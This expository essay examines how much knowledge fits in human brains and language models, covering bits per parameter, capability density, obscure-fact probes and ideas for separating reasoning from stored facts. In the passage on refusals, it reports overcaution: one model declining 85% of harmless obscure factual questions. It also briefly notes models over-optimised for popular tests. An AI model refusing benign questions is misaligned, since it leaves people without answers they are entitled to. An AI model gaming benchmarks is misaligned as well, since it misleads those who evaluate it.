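Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in more detail how much information an average adult speaker has learned about English. For each part of the language, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it.

| What the speaker has learned | Calculation | Best guess in bits |
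|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Syntax | 111 sentences with different structures | about 700 |

The syntax figure comes from counting the ways to group the words of a sentence into nested pairs. Three words allow two groupings, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. Eleven words allow 16,796, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up these bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the interesting structures of English.

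The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Syntax makes up about one part in 18,000. The proportions are much as Hanson would expect, with a few general rules and a very long list of particulars, but the whole list is small enough to almost fit on a floppy disk.

The meanings of words account for 96% of the total, and their share is also the least certain part of the estimate. The calculation treats a meaning as a region in a space with 300 dimensions, and assumes that learning a word roughly halves the uncertainty in each dimension. This may be enough to tell an accordion from a trumpet, but it leaves out most of what people know about accordions. The estimate also omits tone of voice, conversational skill and the knowledge of which words usually go together. *How much information is in a language?* praises the idea but calls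 the assumptions unconvincing. Still, if meanings took ten times as many bits, the total would be only about 15 megabytes.

### Ten bits a second

We can also estimate a limit on what a person can know by measuring how fast people absorb information. Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of such measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A fast typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typing rate is about 10 bits a second. One memory champion memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Another memorised a shuffled deck of cards, which has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Reading and recognising objects are somewhat faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits a second. Zheng and Meister give about 10 bits a second as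 the typical rate, although our senses take in around a billion.

At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in at most 26 megabytes a year, or about 2 gigabytes in 80 years. According to Scientific American, Zheng and Meister also conclude that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. An expert who practises for 10,000 hours takes in at most 45 megabytes in that time, or 225 megabytes if the rate is 50 bits a second.

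However, the rate includes less than it may seem to. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted. But a surgeon has to learn exactly how hard to press, and much tacit knowledge is knowledge of small differences like this. It is hard to say how many bits a second practicing such skills provides.

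Zheng and Meister also consider the objection that the brain learns a great deal unconsciously. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match what they saw, which was a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, so their brains learned at most log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This argument works for simple statistics that are the same across an image, but it is less convincing for a radiologist who has learned to spot hundreds of subtle signs of disease, since each sign may be different.

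Even with generous corrections for all this, one expert's knowledge would probably fit on an ordinary phone. The sceptic's premise 3, that a small agent cannot hold the knowledge it needs, therefore looks wrong for a single field. The sceptic can still cite the higher estimates from synapses, or point out that one expert has very little of a civilisation's knowledge.

### One general method or many narrow ones?

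Even if a person's store of knowledge is small, they might have to build it up separately for each field. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single process can deal efficiently with most real-world problems, so getting better at prediction in one field helps in many others. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers and something that builds, chooses and coordinates them. In that case, improvement in one field mostly doesn't carry over to others, and the essayist expects a considerably slower takeoff.

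"Compact" in this sense means that intelligence is not a collection of separate parts, which is different from having a short description. For example, the essayist counts AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every program that might explain its observations, as an ensemble even though its definition is short. A brain full of specialised circuits could likewise grow from a short genome, so a short genome doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is right.

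The essayist thinks humans are ensembles, mainly because of how we recognise faces. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they do better with human faces. In another study, white babies could recognise familiar faces from four racial groups at three months, but only from their own group at nine months. The essayist argues that this narrowing wouldn't happen if the brain had a fully general method for recognising faces.

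That is good evidence against a single method that never has to adapt. But the babies' abilities changed to suit the faces around them, as you would expect of a general learner that specialises through experience. The case for a general learner would be weaker if babies could learn only the kinds of faces that evolution had prepared them for.

### The no free lunch theorems

The essayist also makes a mathematical argument. If every possible string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, exactly half of the strings that begin the same way continue with a 0. Every method of guessing the next digit, including a coin toss, is therefore right 50% of the time on average. A method that does better than this on orderly strings must do worse on others. The no free lunch theorems extend this result to search and learning in general, showing that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

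The usual reply, which the essayist credits to Yudkowsky among others, is that we don't face all possible problems equally often. If every string were equally likely, the world would be like the list of random telephone numbers, where you can't learn anything about one entry from another. But our world has physical laws, objects that persist, and living things that resemble their parents. We only need a learner that does well in this world, and the theorems only rule out one that does well in every conceivable world.

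The essayist answers that structure comes in degrees, and our world may have too little for a single method to work everywhere. If so, human brains are ensembles because nothing simpler was good enough. The essayist admits that evolution may instead have started with an ensemble and been unable to abandon it.

One commenter replied that the amount of structure isn't the only thing that matters. On a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow peaks in unrelated places, anyone who knows where the peaks are can do very well, but finding one doesn't help you find the next. The commenter thought our world might be partly like this, with simple principles underneath but a lot of historical accident on top. Biology seems a good example, since all life uses much the same chemistry but a doctor still has to learn one disease after another.

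The same commenter proposed a third possibility, an agent that needs a special method for each kind of task but can build new methods as required. The essayist agreed, and had meant the ensemble hypothesis to include such agents, because a fixed set of skills could never cover enough problems. But the essayist still thought these agents had an important limit, because a better way of learning helps them learn new fields faster without making them more accurate in the ones they already know.

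Experiments suggest that training people in one skill does little or nothing to improve unrelated abilities. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found this when they combined the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises. Any improvement was smallest in studies where the comparison group did something equally engaging.

These results show only that practising one skill does little to improve the learner. They aren't evidence against general intelligence, though some people take them that way. The same child can learn both chess and the violin, even if neither helps with the other. Some skills also help indirectly, in ways that short training studies would miss. Learning to read doesn't immediately make someone a better surgeon, but it lets them learn surgery from textbooks.

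### A brain without a culture

The things Byrnes credits to the brain took a long time to appear. Modern humans evolved a few hundred thousand years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If our brain design is 300,000 years old, people went without farming for 96% of that time and without science for even longer.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our success comes mostly from accumulated culture. People copy techniques they could never have invented alone, often without knowing why they work, and each generation adds a little. Henrich's best-known examples are European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had equally good brains but didn't know how to find and prepare the food. Hanson made the same point with his thought experiment about improved humans alone in a forest.

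Byrnes offers an example on the other side. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not do this. So human brains can apparently create something important that nobody taught them.

But grammar may be an unusually easy case. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that syntax makes up only about 700 of the 12.5 million bits a speaker learns about a language, so the children invented a part of language with a very short description. They also did it as a group, among adults who already had farms, tools and medicine. Nothing similar has happened with chip design or surgery, which took people many generations to work out.

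Culture isn't enough without a brain that can learn from it. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to much of the same culture as a child but doesn't learn to read. Henrich's account suggests that our ancestors' crucial advantage was being very good at learning from one another. If so, the small genetic change that set us apart may have improved our ability to copy others more than our ability to think alone. Language models are already excellent at learning from human writing, so they may have more of the crucial ability than Byrnes thinks.

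The cultural reply is much weaker if the AI can read. Byrnes imagines a new superintelligence as a million fast copies of a brilliant mind, none of which has heard of cryptocurrency. They spend a day, which feels to them like months or years, reading about it and trying out the code, and they end up understanding it better than any human expert. A person who read two books a week for 70 years would finish only 7,280, so a machine could easily take in far more of our culture than any person can.

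That plan works best for subjects like cryptocurrency, where nearly everything is in books or code. In other fields the AI would also have to watch skilled people or run its own experiments, and human brains give little reason to think it could skip this. The brain is therefore good evidence that a learner with a fairly short design can master almost any field when a civilisation is there to teach it, but poor evidence that such a learner could quickly rebuild the civilisation's knowledge by itself.

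A short design can also be hard to find. Evolution shaped animal genomes over hundreds of millions of years and, according to Zador, through the lives of countless quadrillions of animals. Byrnes nevertheless expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence will take very little research. One commenter on his essay was unconvinced, because a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but developing them took many years. The commenter expected early versions of a brain-like AI to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as the finished design, and to be useful in some areas long before they could match top human experts.

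## How much knowledge fits in a language model, and which abilities shrink?

Estimates of how much people know rest on typing speeds, memory tests and assumptions about what a word's meaning contains. A language model's knowledge is easier to measure, because a researcher can control all of its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer.

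There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. Multiplying these and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. As with the telephone list, every detail was chosen at random, so a model can't work any of them out and has to store them all.

The probability a model gives to the right answer shows how much it has stored. A model that has stored nothing about someone's university gives each of the 300 options a probability of 1/300, so it is missing log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. If it gives the right one a probability of 1/2, it is missing only 1 bit and must have stored the other 7.2. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits over all the people. They ignored the wording around the facts, because a phrase like "was born on" contains no information about the person. The total is a lower bound on what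 the parameters hold, by the same kind of counting argument that shows random strings don't compress. A model with fewer possible settings than there are possible sets of biographies would have to use the same setting for some of them.

### Two bits per parameter

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures to each fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and it made little difference whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. An exposure is any sentence that states the fact, so one pass through a large collection of web pages might give a model a million exposures to the capital of the United States but only a few to the opening date of a small museum.

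The table gives the main results and what they would mean for a 7-billion-parameter model if the same rates hold at that size.

| Conditions | Bits of useful knowledge per parameter | Capacity with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or 8-bit parameters | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5 billion bits |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 | 11 billion bits |
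| 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 0.7 | 5 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk to one part useful text | about 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, same junk, useful text tagged | about 0.5 | 3.5 billion bits |

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The one in this experiment used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored nearly as much knowledge as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. A model can therefore store a lot of knowledge and still need fairly little computation to run, though this doesn't show that the experts specialise in subjects a person would recognise.

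The junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom came up too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Adding it cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of every useful biography, similar to the name of a reliable website, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. The models apparently learned which source was worth remembering. Real training text contains plenty of junk, so a real model probably stores well below 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

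A model can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half. Models trained on many different wordings of each biography did well. In earlier work, the same researchers found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

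The 14 billion bits in a 7-billion-parameter model come to 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate at 20.5 billion words. That allows less than 0.7 bits per word, which seems plausible for the facts alone because textbooks repeat one another a lot. Storing the exact text would take about 100 billion bits, at 1 bit per letter.

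The million telephone numbers contain 23.25 million bits of information, which a model needs about 12 million parameters to store. At 8 bits per parameter, that makes a 12-megabyte file, four times the size of a plain list. Training a model on the list would also take much longer than copying it. In the largest 1,000-exposure experiment, 64 data-centre chips took eight and a half days to train a model on the names and details of 10 million people, about 65 megabytes of information that an ordinary computer can copy in a second.

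Zheng and Meister's rates imply that someone who practises for 10,000 hours takes in at most 45 to 225 megabytes, which would fill 180 to 900 million parameters at two bits each. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore hold the knowledge of more than 1,000 such experts, even if none of it overlapped. The rates may miss a lot of fine physical skill, and real models store facts less efficiently than the best experimental ones. Still, the sceptic's premise that a small agent cannot hold the knowledge it needs looks doubtful, even for many fields at once, if "small" means that the agent fits on a few disks.

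### What happens when a model is full?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of random symbols and measured how many bits the models saved in describing those strings. The savings grew as they added more strings, then levelled off at the model's capacity. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits weren't used for memorization.

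The difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result may arise because a model that memorises raw strings doesn't have to recognise the same fact in many different sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead and measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter. So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

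Ordinary text has patterns that a model can learn. A model that can do arithmetic can print 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen the answer, so Morris and colleagues didn't want to count that as memorised. They counted only the compression savings beyond those that a larger model, trained on much more text, would give. Models memorised most of the text in small collections. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to learn patterns that also helped with text it hadn't seen.

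Real models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens. It has to discard nearly all of its training text, and it performs well only because so much of that text follows patterns it can reuse.

### The Densing Law

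If developers get better at finding those patterns, smaller models should be able to do the work of larger ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density:

ρ = N_eff / N

Here N is a model's actual number of parameters, and N_eff is the number a reference design would need to get the same test scores. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

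To find N_eff, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models with 5 million to 830 million parameters. They used these models to estimate how errors in predicting correct answers shrink with size. They then used some larger models as well to estimate how scores on five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming rise as those errors shrink. Among 29 open models (which anyone can download), the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version in Nature Machine Intelligence covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. In one case, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion that had come out four months earlier.

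Density, which doesn't measure bits per parameter, can rise because a model uses its capacity for more useful things or because earlier models had barely used theirs. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data. Meta's first LLaMA model had a density below 0.1 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones.

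The trend cannot continue for long if it applies to everything a model knows. At one doubling every 3.5 months, density would rise about 145,000-fold in five years, and a model with 7 million parameters could match one with a trillion. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could store 14 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult has learned roughly that much about the English language alone, so there would be almost no room left for medicine or law.

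### Fourteen hundred obscure questions

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that the Densing Law doesn't apply to facts. Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, published the study in April and has since revised it. It uses 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university, bridge or journal was established. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author.

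Li left out questions whose answers a model could derive from a rule. A model can guess roughly when something was founded, but picking one year out of 500 still takes 9 bits. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size, from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and the top tier holds the questions that none of the six got right.

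Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. Letting a model reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions, since a model can't deduce facts such as the year a bridge opened.

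To see whether newer models store facts more efficiently, Li fitted this equation to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

In this fit, doubling the number of parameters adds about 4.5 points (14.9 × log₁₀ 2). If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should gain 1.29 points a month. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li concludes that procedures such as reasoning and following instructions compress, but facts do not.

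The data clearly rule out a doubling every 3.5 months, but they don't rule out slower progress. The top of the confidence interval would mean a doubling about every 14 months, and the central estimate would mean one every 34 months, or about one over the whole period. Longer training could plausibly explain that single doubling, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100.

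### Does the result hold up?

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the April version in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious mistakes. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some asked about researchers who share their names with others, and one asked when Oxford was founded, which is ambiguous because teaching there began by 1096 but the royal charter came in 1248. The scoring also differed from the paper's description in a way that favored small models, which greatly inflated Li's size estimates for proprietary models. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

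Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 bad questions from the analysis and estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

But the result about time held when Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with separate baselines for each company and each family of models, without the reasoning versions, without the open models that Li had used to sort the questions, and with both ways of scoring. The trend was always within 0.4 points a month of zero.

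Li reported that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models explained 67% of the variation in their scores, while the number in use at one time explained only 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC were less impressed by this finding, pointing out that the numbers in use fall in a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. When they predicted each number from a model's score, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for those in use. The finding agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but is weaker evidence than it first appears.

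Refusals are another possible problem, because a model that declines to answer may still know the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but the newer model refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions and the older one 15%. If open models have also grown more cautious, their refusals could hide progress. The study's April version deducted points for wrong answers but not for refusals, which tends to favour cautious models. The revision scores both as zero, which favours guessing. The trend was −0.10 points a month under the first system and +0.13 under the second, so refusals are unlikely to hide anything close to the predicted 1.29.

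The more important limitation is that Li chose questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. The questions test recall of trivia, and some of the conclusion follows from that choice. Three years of better training could still have let models of a given size remember many more of these facts, and the study found that it didn't. But a surgeon or chip designer mostly needs other kinds of knowledge.

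### How much did reasoning really shrink?

Li also collected companies' published scores on better-known tests and estimated how fast the scores on each test rise for open models of a fixed size.

| Test | What it contains | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
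| MMLU | Easier exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Scores rose fastest on the test that needs the most reasoning, which fits Li's conclusion. MMLU scores may have risen slowly partly because many models were already close to the maximum.

Some of these gains may not be real. Xiao and colleagues warn that developers often include material similar to the tests in the training data, and that some models are over-optimised for popular tests. But a model can memorise leaked answers to factual questions as easily as to science questions, and SimpleQA scores hardly moved. This suggests that leaks aren't the whole explanation, though the evidence is weak because it covers only ten models. Sturb and LawrenceC also distrust the Densing Law because it relies on tiny reference models and counts parameters rather than computation, so developers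 could raise density just by using more computation to train small models.

Distillation from larger models may also explain small models' gains. Xiao and colleagues checked models compressed by distillation or pruning (deleting the less useful parts of a network), and only one was denser than the model it came from. But distillation seems to work well for reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, found clear improvements in logic and mathematics even in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

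A skill learned this way fits in the small model, so it counts as compression. But this doesn't show that anyone could have found the skill with a small model alone. Someone first had to train a system almost 100 times as large, and the small model's parameter count doesn't reflect the resources used for that training.

Reasoning models also write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which partly replaces storage with extra computation for each question. A Go program does the same when it searches for a move instead of retrieving a stored one. This matters less for the Densing Law, which covers models before developers train them to reason at length, but it probably explains some of the rapid gains on GPQA.

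### Where does professional expertise fall?

Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring professional knowledge directly. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the applied sciences. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Across the 15 models they tested, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Training in step-by-step reasoning raised the scores for logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding people's minds.

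A distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems but 59.1% on GPQA. GPQA requires less difficult reasoning, but it also requires a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science, which the model didn't have enough of. Professional work often requires this kind of knowledge too. For example, an engineer who reasons well may still choose the wrong alloy if they don't know how it behaves.

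This suggests that professional knowledge doesn't shrink. However, Zhou and colleagues compared three families of models at one stage of AI development, so their results don't show whether a newer model of the same size would hold more knowledge. It might, since open models of a fixed size gained about 24 points a year on GPQA in Li's figures. Better reasoning probably accounts for much of that gain, because a model that can reason about chemistry can derive some facts it never memorised.

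Developers can also change which facts a model stores. A new model with as many parameters as an old one, but trained on more chemistry and fewer lists of bridges, may store more of what a chemist needs while its score on Li's questions stays the same or falls. One commenter on the replication expected developers to stop spending training on the most obscure facts because they have little economic value. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with tagged text shows that the choice and labelling of sources can make a large difference. Professional knowledge could therefore become denser for a while even if no individual fact takes fewer bits.

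Expertise is therefore likely to be a mixture of reasoning and memorized facts. A doctor can work out many symptoms from an understanding of how the heart pumps blood, but has to memorize or look up a drug's name and usual dose, which are more arbitrary. Nobody has measured the proportions for a whole profession, and they surely differ between fields such as mathematics and tax law.

The arbitrary part of a profession's knowledge would probably fit in a language model even if none of it compressed. If a profession requires a million separate facts, ten times the generous allowance for a chess master's chunks, and each takes 50 bits, the total is 50 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would take 25 million parameters, less than 0.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model. If real training were only a tenth as efficient, the facts would still take less than 4%. A system could also leave out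 many of the facts and look them up, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposes for a small "cognitive core".

Much of the knowledge that models lack is seldom written down. Li found that a model's chance of knowing a fact depends much more on how often text states that fact than on how famous its subject is. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Models got founding years right more often for journals than for towns with similar coverage on Wikipedia. The same presumably applies to professional knowledge. Thousands of documents give the standard dose of a common drug, but perhaps none explains how an experienced surgeon can tell by touch that a stitch is about to tear. If none does, a model ten times as large would have room for that knowledge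 but still couldn't learn it from text.

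## Can reasoning be separated from knowledge?

If reasoning compresses well and facts do not, one way to make an AI much smaller is to leave out most of the facts. Karpathy argued for this in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview Patel published in October 2025. He said that training a neural network on internet text does two unrelated things. It gives the network knowledge, and it builds internal procedures for noticing patterns and solving problems. Karpathy wants to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge. The result, which he calls a cognitive core, could plan an experiment but might have to look up the date of a battle.

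Karpathy wants models to memorise less mainly because he thinks memorisation makes them reason worse. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. People remember so little that they have to look for general patterns, which he considers an advantage. A model can fall back on something similar it has memorised, and he suspected that this was why AI agents did poorly at tasks unlike anything on the internet. His evidence for that is weaker now that large models have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

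When Patel asked how big the core would have to be, Karpathy guessed about a billion parameters. Patel expected it to be much smaller, since the best models of a given ability had shrunk about a hundredfold in two years. Karpathy replied, from intuition, that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". At Zheng and Meister's rates, what a person takes in during 10,000 hours of practice would fill at most 900 million parameters. A billion-parameter core could therefore also hold one profession's knowledge if the procedures took up little of the space.

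The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a more extreme version ten years earlier. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) defines intelligence distillation as minimising the description length of a system capable of open-ended self-improvement, using AI that can improve AI. This system only has to be able to learn, whereas Karpathy's core has to be useful as soon as it is finished. Drexler's definition turns premise 5 of the argument for a fast takeoff into an engineering goal, but it assumes that someone already has a self-improving AI to do the work.

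### How to build a core

Developers usually make small models by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of a text and receives a penalty of −log q(w), where q(w) is the probability it gave to the word w that actually came next. Distillation replaces that single word with the probabilities p that the teacher gives to every word in the vocabulary:

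penalty = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a sentence that ends with the word "five". Ordinary training penalises a model that predicted the numeral "5" as heavily as one that predicted "sausage". A teacher model would give "5" a fairly high probability, so a student model trained on those probabilities is penalised less for predicting it. The student therefore gets much more information from each word. Goedecke thinks this is one reason small models have become so good. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on the MMLU exam questions, while a later Google model with about 3 billion scored 65%.

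Distillation doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge by itself, because the teacher's probabilities reflect both. A commenter suggested a possible solution under *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum essay that proposed much the same idea as Karpathy's post on the cognitive core a few weeks before it. The teacher could write out the facts that each problem requires, and the student would see them along with the problem, so it would gain little from memorising them. The drawback is that the commenter would also run the teacher whenever the student is used, to supply the facts.

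Another approach is to rewrite the training text. Simon Willison's Weblog quotes a 2024 post in which Karpathy said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in training text. For example, a report on a collapsed bridge may contain excellent engineering reasoning, but a model trained to predict every word must also learn the names and dates. A large model could turn the report into an exercise that supplies the facts and requires only the reasoning. Karpathy expected models to grow before they shrank, because each one would help write better training data for the next. He thought that with a perfect training set, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would seem smart by 2024 standards, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

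If he is right, the first team to have a cognitive core will probably have built a very large model already. That is hard to reconcile with a tiny project starting from nothing and overtaking the world. The rewritten text also poses a problem, which Karpathy raised in 2025. Models produce much less varied text than people do (he said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes), and a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output.

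*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler way to withhold facts. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders. A model that never sees the word "Paris" can't learn that Paris is the capital of France. When someone asks the finished model a question, the program replaces the names again and restores them in the answer. This should work well for withholding trivia like the answers to Li's probes, which nearly all concern a named person or institution. But much professional knowledge isn't attached to a name, so a model could still learn, for example, that steel weakens in a fire.

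### Where to put the facts

A model that stores few facts has to get them from an outside source. In the simplest kind of retrieval, a program converts the question and every document in a library into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's input.

The facts can also stay inside the model, in a separate set of parameters. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then split every group into 16 smaller ones three more times, which gave four levels with 65,536 groups at the last. In their main experiments, each group at the first three levels had its own block of parameters. A document about metals would update the main network and the blocks for its own topics, but not the blocks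 for football, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite rare facts. To answer a question, the system loads only the matching blocks, which together are about a tenth the size of the main network.

The Apple researchers tested this on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the elements that appear least often in the training text. With the memory blocks, it got 83%. The researchers also compared the blocks with simple retrieval on seven tests that need specific knowledge.

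| Help given to a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Storage | Computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1× | 46.9% |
| Retrieval from raw web pages | 70 terabytes | 2.3× | 46.1% |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 21 gigabytes | 1.7× | 49.2% |
| Learned memory blocks | 42 gigabytes | 1.1× | 52.4% |

Retrieval probably looks worse here than it should, because these models weren't trained to follow instructions or use search results. A smaller model also scored higher with both methods than with either one alone. Pouransari and colleagues focused mostly on storing rare facts, though, and left improving reasoning to future work.

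Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, did measure reasoning in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their memory table, Engram, handles stock phrases and names. An ordinary language model needs about six layers of processing to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the first layers register only that Wales is a country. Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into addresses in a huge table, then fetches the numbers stored there. It scales the numbers down towards zero if they don't fit the context so far, and feeds the result into the network's calculations.

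Since the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the numbers in advance from cheap, slower memory. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed a model by less than 3%. Like a mixture-of-experts model, a model with Engram can therefore store a lot of knowledge and still take little compute to run.

### Does memory get in the way?

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same text and gave each the same number of active parameters, 3.8 billion.

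| Model | Total parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 billion | 15.2% | 26.8% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | 28.3% | 37.8% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Mixture of experts with Engram | 26.7 billion | 30.7% | 40.8% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| The same with a larger table | 39.5 billion | 30.6% | 38.4% | 57.5% | 51.8% |

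Replacing some of the experts with a memory table called Engram raised the model's mixed-reasoning score by 5 points but its trivia score by only 1.9. Cheng and colleagues explain this by showing that the network no longer needs its early layers to rebuild familiar phrases. The fifth layer of the model with Engram was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it, which left more layers for harder work.

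This partly supports Karpathy, because storing facts in the same parts of a model that do the reasoning seems to make the reasoning worse. But Cheng and colleagues reduced this effect by giving the model a better place to store facts, and it ended up with slightly more knowledge than before. Their result is therefore no reason to think that a model would reason better with less knowledge.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile with the cognitive core. The mixture-of-experts model has 22.6 billion more parameters than the ordinary one but does about the same amount of computation per word. It scored 16 points higher on trivia and 13 points higher on mathematics. If the extra parameters stored only facts, you would expect the gain in mathematics to be small. But a 2024 study by Jelassi and others, cited by Pouransari and colleagues, found that adding experts keeps improving memorisation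 while reasoning levels off.

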